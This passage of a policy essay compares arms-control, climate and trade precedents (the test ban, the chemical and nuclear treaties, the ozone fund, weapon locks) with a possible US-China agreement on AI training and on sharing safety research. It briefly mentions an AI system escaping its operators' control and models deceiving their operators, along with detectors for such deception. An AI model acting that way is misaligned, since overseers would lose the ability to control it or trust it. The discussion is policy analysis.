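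Russia signed the test ban on 24 September 1996. About three weeks later, officials at a White House meeting told the Commerce Department not to approve the Convex and IBM applications. Commerce returned them "without action", which blocked the sales without a formal rejection. The IBM machine ran at 780 MTOPS, well under the speed limits, but the laboratory could have raised its speed to 7,000 or more by adding processors. Commerce had not received an application for the SPP 2000.

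American computers reached both laboratories anyway. Silicon Graphics had shipped four to Chelyabinsk-70 in September without a licence, on the understanding that they would model water pollution. IBM's Russian subsidiary sold 16 smaller computers to a Russian intermediary, knowing they were for Arzamas-16. The 16 arrived by lorry from the Netherlands in early October, days before Washington refused the other IBM machine. A 17th followed in February 1997. These details come from the Justice Department's account in *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (USIS Washington File, 1998).

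Mikhailov announced the purchases at a press conference on 13 January 1997. He said that Russia would obey the test ban and design its warheads with simulated explosions, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*. IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid $8.67 million in fines. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003 and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 to settle civil charges, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported. Russia at first refused to return the IBM machines. In September 1999 the US and Russian governments announced that Russia had moved them to a civilian computing centre, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*.

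Both governments linked the computers to other issues. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russians Cry "Foul" After Ban on Computer Sales*, a Russian official said that Washington had promised Moscow two supercomputers for signing the test ban. The State Department denied any such promise. Its spokesman also warned that a Russian refusal to help resolve the dispute "would jeopardize US-Russian cooperation", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997).

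Joint work on keeping nuclear arsenals safe still continued. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997) reports that in February 1997, a month after Mikhailov's announcement, the two sides agreed on three new projects using only unclassified information. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, although Washington had not agreed to supply Russian weapons laboratories with supercomputers.

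The dispute shows that the test ban and the technology contest were not strictly separable. Suppose the ban was worth 7 to Russia if it could buy American computers and 2 if it could not. Export controls then reduced the ban's value by 5, so *c*, the part of the payoff that depends on both issues together, is −5. Russia would still sign, because 2 is better than nothing. Computing also affected what the ban was worth to Washington. When the US Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in October 1999, opponents doubted that simulation could replace tests and that monitors would detect small explosions.

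The practical loss to Russia was probably modest, since the machines it wanted could not fully replace testing. The Cox Report, a 1999 congressional study, estimated that complete three-dimensional models of a warhead needed at least a million MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The smuggled IBM computers had a combined capacity of about 10,000 MTOPS. The report also cites the US Energy Department's judgement that China would need powerful computers more than any other country if it kept to the test ban. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) disputed other parts of the congressional study, including its allegations that China had stolen warhead secrets.

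The treaty banned nuclear tests but had no rules about the computers that substituted for them, so negotiators could finish the text without deciding who would get which machine. That would not be possible with a limit on AI training that worked by counting chips, because the chips would be the subject of the agreement.

### Emissions and the technologies for cutting them

Climate agreements regulate greenhouse gases. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country sets its own target and chooses how to meet it, so neither the United States nor China has to give up a technology or share one. They compete over solar panels, batteries and electric cars, in which China leads. Washington mostly tries to keep these Chinese products out of the American market, whereas with advanced chips it tries to keep American products out of China. The main barriers, in addition to any general tariffs on Chinese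 goods, are these:

| Product | US tariffs on Chinese goods | Import bans |
|---|---|---|
| Solar cells and panels | Anti-dumping duties since 2012; a separate tariff rose from 25% to 50% in September 2024 | Since June 2022, goods with any content from Xinjiang, unless the importer shows that no forced labour was involved |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 25% on car batteries since September 2024 and on other types since January 2026, up from 7.5% | The Xinjiang rule applies here too |
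| Electric cars | 100% since September 2024, up from 25% | Cars with certain Chinese-linked connectivity software from model year 2027, and hardware from 2030 |

China withholds some technology of its own. In July 2025 it began requiring licences to export methods for making certain battery materials.

These barriers do make cutting emissions more expensive. By 2024 American buyers were paying more than twice the world price for solar panels. But competition in clean technology also serves the goal of a climate agreement. If Chinese and American companies race to make cheaper batteries, emissions become easier to cut in both countries. By contrast, a race to train more powerful AI systems works directly against a limit on training them.

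Limits on emissions can also change which countries are ahead economically. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, partly because it exempted China and India from its limits. The Paris Agreement avoided this problem by letting governments set their own targets, with no penalty for missing them, and it was easier to keep apart from economic rivalry partly because it demanded less.

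Washington and Beijing managed to keep climate cooperation separate from their trade dispute over solar panels. In November 2014 President Obama and Xi Jinping announced national emissions targets together, which helped make the Paris Agreement possible. The following month the US Commerce Department approved new duties on Chinese solar panels, but the climate cooperation continued.

### How the climate talks were tied to the wider relationship

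John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, wanted to protect the climate talks from disputes over trade, Taiwan and human rights. When he visited Tianjin in September 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him by video link that the United States hoped climate cooperation would be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. Although Wang rejected the principle of keeping climate separate, Beijing continued to do so for a while. Ten weeks later the two governments issued a joint declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, promising to work together on subjects such as methane.

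Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Three days later China's foreign ministry announced that it was cancelling or suspending talks and cooperation in eight areas, including military contacts, drug enforcement and climate. Nothing in the climate talks had caused the break. Beijing lost little by suspending them, since it could keep building solar and wind farms without them, while the Biden administration had made them a priority. Kerry objected that the suspension punished the whole world, especially developing countries.

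Biden and Xi agreed in Bali in November 2022 to resume the talks. Relations soured again the next February, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, and Kerry did not get to Beijing until July 2023. In the Sunnylands statement that November, the two countries backed tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and put a joint climate working group into operation.

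In May 2024 a dispute over clean technology tested the climate talks. Kerry's successor, John Podesta, hosted his Chinese counterpart, Liu Zhenmin, in Washington on 8 and 9 May. On 14 May Biden announced the 100% tariff on electric cars, along with the increases for batteries and solar cells. Beijing protested, but Podesta still travelled there for more talks in September. The talks had continued despite a dispute over products that cut emissions, although a politician's visit to Taiwan had stopped them two years earlier.

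Since 2025 the obstacle has been a different one, the Trump administration's lack of interest in climate cooperation. On his first day back in office President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month he also announced that the country would leave the UN climate convention, under which governments negotiate. China has continued to set targets, and in September 2025 Xi promised to cut its net emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. Talks between the two countries lapsed, and the Trump administration would have had little reason to continue them even if relations with Beijing had been excellent.

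### How different AI is

The test ban did not cover supercomputers, and the Paris Agreement does not allocate solar panels, whereas a limit on AI training might have to set rules for chips. This difference is real but smaller than premise 5 suggests. Washington's export controls made the test ban less valuable to Russia, and its tariffs made emissions cuts more expensive, but governments reached agreements anyway. The difference also matters only for AI agreements that restrain contested technology. A line for reporting accidents is more like the climate talks than like a limit on chips. Treaties on chemicals and nuclear fuel are a harder test of the premise because they did regulate goods under export control.

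A government can disrupt cooperation even on an easily separated issue by linking it to something else. The two countries can use the incident channel agreed in September 2026 without revealing where China gets its chips or how either country trains its models. Beijing could still suspend the channel after another visit to Taiwan, as it suspended the climate talks. It would be more reluctant if it relied on American warnings, because closing the channel would then put China at risk too.

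## Treaties on technologies that were also under export control

Governments have signed treaties on chemicals and nuclear fuel while withholding those goods from some of the other signatories. AI would therefore not be the first technology covered by both a treaty and export controls, so premise 5 is false as stated. The earlier cases may still differ from AI in who withheld the goods from whom and in how much the goods mattered to the rivals.

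### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, bans weapons that can be made from ordinary industrial chemicals. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas, so the Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. A country may make a toxic chemical for industry, farming or medicine as long as the type and amount fit that use, and international inspectors visit chemical plants to check.

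*Article XI* of the Chemical Weapons Convention also commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and information for peaceful purposes (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Members may not keep restrictions on peaceful trade with each other that are incompatible with the treaty.

Western governments were restricting trade in chemicals before the Chemical Weapons Convention was signed. Iraq had built its chemical arsenal in the 1980s mostly with supplies from Western companies, and in 1985 a number of governments began to coordinate their export controls through an informal body, the Australia Group. Zanders and French (1999) write in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that these controls in principle treated members of the Convention no better than outsiders. The controls also covered some chemicals that the Convention did not list. Developing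 countries argued that the Convention had its own trade rules and needed no others.

In August 1992, as negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention were ending, the Australia Group's members promised to review their controls "with the aim of removing such measures" for countries that fully complied with the Convention. A 1993 editorial, *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the group a stop-gap and suggested that monitoring could replace any controls that hindered peaceful trade. But the Australia Group (1994) maintained that its licensing was already consistent with Article XI, because it blocked only exports that would assist weapons programmes. The promise probably helped to win over developing countries, but the controls are still in force more than thirty years later, and 42 countries and the European Union took part in the annual meeting of the Australia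 Group (2026) in June. If Washington offered to relax its chip controls after China had accepted limits on AI, Beijing would have reason to ask that the controls be relaxed first.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has still succeeded. Nearly every country has joined, including the United States and China, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Zanders and French argue that rivals can negotiate over a weapon separately from other weapons only if they assign it the same military role. In the late 1940s the United States wanted nerve gas to stop massed Soviet armies, so a ban would have weakened its defence against conventional attack. By the 1980s American chemical weapons served mainly to deter Soviet ones, and each side could give them up if the other did. Egypt refused to join because Arab governments saw chemical weapons as an answer to Israel's nuclear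 weapons. An AI agreement would meet the same obstacle if Washington were counting on AI to offset China's larger navy.

### Nuclear fuel

The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or, if they run for longer, for a bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore agreed not to acquire them and to admit inspectors. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and to trade in the technology.

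In 1974 India, which had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions for nuclear sales. *Australia Group*, a paper from the Indian defence institute IDSA, notes that the suppliers' group acquired a comprehensive mandate only after the Cold War. The suppliers withhold enrichment technology even from some countries that comply with the treaty, and developing countries have long complained that this breaches Article IV, which covers the sharing of peaceful nuclear technology.

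The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members. They were rivals in nuclear weapons, but they agreed to withhold nuclear technology from other countries. Washington also restricted nuclear exports to the Soviet Union, but this had little effect because the Soviets could already build their own reactors and bombs.

In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use nuclear inspectors to steal industrial secrets, according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control. West Germany accepted inspections anyway, partly to show the Soviets that it was not building a bomb, which would give them less reason to attack.

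The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran comes closer to the AI case because it regulated equipment that the United States was trying to keep from Iran. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and run about 5,000 centrifuges at its main plant. In return, it got sanctions relief and an approved channel for buying controlled nuclear goods. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits until the United States withdrew in 2018. But the limits applied only to Iran, and China would be unlikely to accept limits on AI that did not also bind the United States.

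### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its negotiators found ways to make trade and commercial rivalry help the agreement. The case does not test premise 5, however, because no government was withholding CFCs from a military rival.

Chemical companies were competing to develop substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, an American company and the largest CFC producer, publicly backed international limits in 1986, and European producers suspected that American companies had substitutes ready. The Montreal Protocol restricted the old chemicals and left companies free to compete over the new ones, so their rivalry sped up the switch. Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members, which meant a country that refused to join could lose both suppliers and customers.

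China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because they expected switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals to be expensive. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover developing countries' costs, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if the two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund did not resolve who could use the new technology, and Indian companies complained that Western ones asked very high prices for it or refused to license it.

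### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. Its members spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol to add them and had a 218-page draft when the United States rejected it on 25 July 2001.

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave several reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The chemicals used in weapons come from a limited number of recognisable chemical plants, but almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and inspectors could visit only a few. They would probably miss a secret programme, yet they might learn a company's production capacity or how it arranged its equipment to work more efficiently. They might also expose American research on defences against biological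 attack. Dando and Whitby (2025) report that Mahley later said Washington had been concerned that so many delegations took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model.

The talks also included a dispute over export controls. Mahley complained that one delegation wanted members to dissolve any parallel control regimes once the protocol took effect, and said Washington would never accept this. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) names Iran, India, Pakistan and China as the leaders of this effort. They proposed that a country that refused to export an item should have to defend the refusal before a panel of experts, whose decision would be binding. Ward objected that the exporter could win only by revealing its intelligence on the buyer.

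Ward, who later became US ambassador to the organisation that enforces the chemical treaty, argues that the dispute over export controls would have defeated the protocol even if Washington had kept negotiating. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, call the American decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that by the first half of 2001 the protocol was clearly going to miss its year-end deadline, but few governments expected Washington to abandon the whole negotiation. Export controls were a serious obstacle but probably not the decisive one, since Mahley held that no redrafting could make inspections work. The episode is a warning for AI because China was among the governments that used talks on a shared danger to attack American export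 controls.

### Which of these solutions would work for AI

Treaties that restrict a technology by its purpose suit some AI risks. The United States and China could forbid anyone to build a model for designing pathogens, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids making nerve gas for war. This approach would not work for training general-purpose models, which have no single purpose to forbid.

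Limits on quantity avoid the question of purpose. In a 1922 treaty, the naval powers capped their battleship tonnage, with Japan allowed three-fifths as much as the United States or Britain. The equivalent for AI would be a cap on computing power. Tonnage was still a stable measure ten years later, but AI developers learn to train better models with the same computing power, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap. Japan also came to resent its share, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

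Quantity limits work poorly for anything that is easy to copy. During the biological weapons talks, Russia proposed a threshold for each pathogen, and laboratories holding less than that amount would be presumed innocent. Ward feared that this would protect weapons programmes. A small sample of bacteria can also be grown into a large one. Quantity limits would have a similar problem with model weights, but not with chips.

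Negotiators can also write trade controls into the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention eventually barred its members from trading some listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and the Montreal Protocol did the same for CFCs. An AI treaty could reserve the best chips for countries that accepted its limits. But Washington already refuses to sell those chips to China, so China would not be threatened by losing access to them. The treaty would have to offer China something it lacks.

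That offer would reward restraint, as the ozone fund did. The fund paid for chemicals that did less damage to the ozone layer, so each payment served the treaty's purpose. But chips given to China as a reward would add to the computing power that a safety agreement might be meant to limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same weakness, because help with nuclear energy also brings a country closer to being able to build a bomb. The treaty therefore requires inspections of what the country does with the help.

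### Vaynman and Volpe's two scales

Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why governments can control some technologies with both civilian and military uses but not others. The first factor they consider is how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart. When the uses look alike, governments need close inspection to catch cheating. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more an inspector learns about things unrelated to the agreement.

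A technology falls into what they call the "dead zone" when it is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Governments need intrusive inspections to trust an agreement on such a technology, but cannot accept them because the inspections would reveal too much. The table gives examples from the 24 technologies in their study, some of which changed category over time.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
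|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements, with few obstacles to checking them | Warships and aircraft: agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons since 1970, cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s illustrate the dead zone, where a technology is hard to tell from a weapon and inspecting it could expose other secrets. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Moscow wanted the proposed ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Washington insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might expose sensitive information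 about other American space programmes.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and armed forces and businesses will use AI so widely that neither government will want to show that code to the other. They suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than what they possess, though they accept that states could then respond only after the damage is done. That would be of little use if an AI system escaped its operators' control and nobody could stop it.

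Their evidence gives this forecast only limited support. They did not test AI, and they left out technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors. Their five dead-zone cases include motor vehicles, which nobody seriously tried to negotiate limits on. They also give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores, rating both as having military uses that are narrow and hard to tell apart from their wide civilian uses. Yet they put chemistry outside the dead zone and biology inside it. The scores therefore cannot explain why governments accepted inspections of chemical plants but not of biological laboratories.

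Mahley's explanation, that chemical plants are fewer and easier to recognise, is more convincing, and it makes part of the AI problem look easier. The largest training runs need data centres that draw as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies can afford them. A limit on such runs would apply to both military and civilian models, so inspectors would not have to tell the two apart, though they might still learn commercial or military secrets. Running a finished model takes far less equipment, so a rule on how people use models would have to cover even more sites than the biological protocol.

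### Objections to the nuclear comparison

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects modelling AI rules on the nuclear treaty. It describes the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. Bomb-makers need plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but smugglers get them into China, which may also learn to make its own. Anyone can copy a finished model.

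The contrast with nuclear materials is overdrawn. Uranium ore is fairly common, and the hard part is building the machines to enrich it, much as the hard part of making advanced chips is building the machines that print them. Nuclear technology has also leaked. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which later built a bomb. The argument about copying is stronger, because people can copy a finished AI model but not enriched uranium. That argument counts against trying to keep finished models from spreading, but much less against limiting the training of new ones.

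The commentary also argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful with each improvement. Once two countries can destroy each other, a few more warheads change little, so they can tolerate an unequal limit. If every improvement in AI brings some advantage, relative gains matter more, and the two countries have more to argue about wherever negotiators set the limit. The commentary allows that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give the first country to build it a lasting lead. That would make either side even more reluctant to stop while behind.

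It recommends bodies that set common standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Such bodies could help with testing and accident reports, but aviation rules do not require a country to give up better aircraft.

### What is unusual about AI

The difficulties AI presents also arose in earlier cases, but not in the same combination or to the same degree. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers while competing to build better missiles. They also kept missile technology from each other, but neither needed the other's parts. Many countries depended on foreign suppliers for nuclear fuel, but the two superpowers were suppliers themselves and wanted much the same controls. The chemical weapons treaty is a partial precedent, since the United States and China both joined it even though China was outside the Australia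 Group. But chemical weapons had lost much of their military value by then, and the export controls covered only a small part of the chemical trade.

The United States and China are the two countries whose agreement on AI matters most. The United States is withholding chips that China wants, and both countries expect AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. No earlier treaty between major rivals had to deal with all of these conditions at once. Premise 5 is therefore defensible only as the narrower claim that these conditions make a limit on AI training harder to negotiate than the earlier treaties, but not impossible.

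China's dependence on American chips may also be temporary. If Huawei and its suppliers catch up, export controls will matter less and the two countries will be more like the superpowers of 1972, each able to build what an agreement would limit. Washington could then more easily discuss a limit without reopening its export policy, but it would have less to offer Beijing in return.

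## Safety knowledge that also makes AI more capable

Premise 1 is that reducing the risks of AI means restraining chips, models or know-how. A government can also reduce a danger by sharing know-how. If American researchers learn how to stop models from helping people make pathogens, Americans are safer when Chinese developers use the method too, since an epidemic could start anywhere. But some of the knowledge that makes a model safer also makes it more capable, and by sharing it Washington would help the developers it is trying to hold back with export controls.

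### Three ways a safety method can help a rival

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, describes how some methods can make a model safer and more useful at the same time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. The model learns to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions if raters mark such answers down, and to be helpful if they reward clear, correct answers. When OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022, raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original with 175 billion. Chinese developers have used the technique for years, so Washington can no longer withhold the basic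 idea.

A safety test can also become training material. Researchers test whether a model can break into computers by setting up practice systems with known flaws and writing a program that checks whether each attack worked. A developer who wants a model to get better at hacking can run it through the same exercises thousands of times and reward the attempts that succeed.

Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, can also help a competitor, though more slowly. Researchers hope to use it to check whether a model is safe. In March 2022 a team at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in a text and copy what came next. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) cited this research as one inspiration for a language model design that needs less computing power. The standard design compares every word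 in a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. Poli and colleagues used small exercises, such as recalling which items had appeared together, to find where less demanding designs fell short. Their own design came close to the quality of a GPT model while using less computing power, and its central operation ran 100 times faster than the standard one on very long texts.

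RAND worries about such advances because they are most valuable to developers short of chips, such as Chinese companies. But Hyena did not replace the standard design in leading models, and its inventors might have thought of their exercises without the work on induction heads. RAND mentions only "a few cases". The evidence that interpretability helps competitors is much weaker than the evidence for human feedback, which every leading developer has used.

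### Comparing areas of research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine the problem area by area. They identify four risks of working on AI safety with a rival:

- The work may make the most advanced AI more capable. A country that would rather have had the improvement to itself loses by this even if everyone gains equally.
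- It may help the rival more than it helps oneself, which matters most to the country in the lead.
- It may expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who estimate what AI hackers could do to a power grid need to know where the grid is weak.
- It may give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then judge four areas of research against these risks, basing their ratings on reasoning about each area rather than on experiments.

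| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

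Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule for what a company does when a model crosses a danger threshold. They score lowest because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries.

Verification means checking a claim, for example about how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Rivals can limit in advance what a check will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty did this for observation flights by specifying the resolution of onboard sensors. Designing checks together is riskier if it requires detailed knowledge of each side's hardware, or if one side plants a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to look for flaws.

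Shared infrastructure ranges from software for running tests to a joint computing centre. The software carries little risk, but a partner could use a computing centre built for safety experiments to develop something harmful.

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers often have to find ways to get a model's best performance, and what they learn can improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised performance on many tasks and is now part of some developers' standing instructions to their models. Tests for help with pathogens or cyberattacks also draw on expertise that governments keep secret. Rivals would reveal much less by collaborating on tests for false or biased answers, or on the theory of how to make any test reliable.

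Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols may suit rivals best, but they say governments need not avoid the other two areas, and they rate none of the risks higher than moderate. They did not assess the benefits, so a low risk rating does not show that cooperation in an area would achieve much. Protocols may be safe to share largely because they contain little that is new. The comparison also leaves out interpretability and training models to behave well, although the paper mentions human feedback as a safety method that improves performance. The two areas it favours concern how to describe and check safety, and a country could share everything it knew about both without telling its rival how to build a safe model.

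*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) takes a more optimistic view. Its more than 100 contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It describes research on managing AI's risks as often "an area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property, and compares this with the way Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. It also cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of cooperation on risk evaluations, although they considered evaluations one of the two harder areas for cooperation.

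The comparison with aircraft makers is only partly apt. A crash can put passengers off flying with any airline, and an AI disaster might likewise damage trust in every developer. But a lesson about a faulty rudder does little to make a rival's aircraft faster, whereas AI safety knowledge can also make a rival's models more capable. The United States and China, unlike Boeing and Airbus, are also preparing for a possible war with each other. The exception for sensitive intellectual property also covers much of what Washington would be reluctant to share. Even so, the two governments seem willing to discuss a harder subject, how to assess advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that their dialogue would cover it.

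### Locks on nuclear weapons

Washington has faced this choice before, over the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. In the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons at bases in Europe, some for use by allied forces, and worried that someone might set one off without authority. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all the weapons in NATO commands, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*.

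An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans, so Washington wanted Moscow to have such locks too. That December the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech meant partly for a Soviet audience. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were simple enough that the United States could share basic designs without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Soviet engineers could then build their own locks without having to trust American parts.

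After 11 September 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to share its technology for locking nuclear weapons with Pakistan and decided it could not, according to a New York Times report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). The newspaper cited legal restrictions and said Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. According to RAND, American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it felt surer of its control over them, which would increase the overall danger. The United States gave Pakistan other help with nuclear security instead. Pakistan's Foreign Office called the newspaper's account distorted and said its "red lines" on such cooperation had always been clear (Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted*, 2007).

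The United States and China never got as far as sharing the locks. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that cooperation on nuclear science, power and civil safety followed the political opening of the early 1970s, and that China was eager to learn. In the 1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories also worked together on guarding nuclear material, but those exchanges collapsed in 1999 amid the Cox Report's allegations of Chinese spying. A joint nuclear security centre opened outside Beijing in 2016. Rivalry has since derailed official engagement, and experts met there unofficially in July 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026).

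Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compared American efforts to share nuclear safety technology in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He concluded that sharing takes more than a common interest in preventing accidents, and depends heavily on how complicated the technology is and how much the experts trust each other. A government can share a simple device by describing it. For a complicated one, engineers from both countries must work closely together, and each side risks exposing secrets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that this bears on proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". RAND similarly concludes that a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances favoured it. American and Russian scientists had more such contact by the 1990s, which may help explain why their work on nuclear safety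 survived the supercomputer dispute.

By Ding's reasoning, the easiest AI safety methods to share are those that researchers can explain without revealing how their models work. For example, a recommendation to remove papers on dangerous pathogens from a model's training data fits in one sentence. But building a system that detects when a particular model is deceiving its operators may take months of work with that model, and a foreign partner in that work would learn a great deal about the model. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials have recommended safety talks partly for the insight they would give into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Because this rationale is public, it gives Chinese officials a reason to keep their best engineers away from the talks.

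The nuclear precedent is also more favourable to cooperation than many AI cases, because locks on nuclear weapons do not make them more powerful, while training a model on human feedback makes it a better product.

### Better brakes and faster driving

A safety method can increase danger even if it doesn't make a model more capable. RAND compares such methods to "seatbelts and brakes" that might help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". An army has limited use for an AI system that often fails. If American researchers showed China how to make the system more reliable, Chinese commanders might put it in charge of more equipment, and its remaining faults could then start a crisis.

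Suppose China uses an AI system in 100 places, and each year it causes a serious accident in 4% of them, or 4 accidents. A better safety method cuts the rate to 3%, but China then uses the system in 150 places and has 4.5 accidents a year. If the rate falls by a quarter, the number of accidents still rises when use grows by more than a third.

Whether use would grow that much depends on what is limiting it. Bengio and colleagues call concerns about reliability and security a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents, which supports RAND's objection. But if the Chinese military were afraid of falling behind, it might deploy an unreliable system anyway, and safety improvements would then reduce accidents. The objection is also much weaker for misuse, because a safeguard against helping terrorists make pathogens doesn't give armies a reason to use AI more widely.

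Supporters of sharing can reply that China's researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. They already work with Americans on many of them. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, though most of the American work has no foreign co-author. US export controls also don't cover published methods. RAND accepts that withholding an insight may only delay its discovery, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

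If China would find a method in six months anyway, the United States loses at most six months of advantage by sharing it now, but the sharing also brings at most six months of extra safety. The argument that China would find the method anyway therefore makes sharing less important without showing that it is worthwhile. The argument is more persuasive if Chinese companies look harder for ways to make their models more capable than for ways to make them safe, because they would then soon find whatever made a model more capable but might take years to find or adopt the safeguards. There is some reason to expect this, because research on the safety of the most advanced models is a newer field in China than in the United States.

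RAND recommends concentrating on less technical subjects, such as how to manage risks, when a model's abilities should cause alarm, and how to report incidents. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of it. RAND admits that cooperation on these subjects might also encourage faster AI development, though it would reveal fewer technical secrets. It would also be less useful to an engineer whose model had started deceiving its operators.

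### The 25-to-2 rule

Sheehan (2026), a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes a more permissive standard in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He wants the two countries to improve safety in parallel without a binding agreement. He accepts that there is a fine line between working out how to test for an ability and how to build it. But he writes that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a method that would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. If the technical details are too risky to discuss, the two sides can talk about testing more generally.

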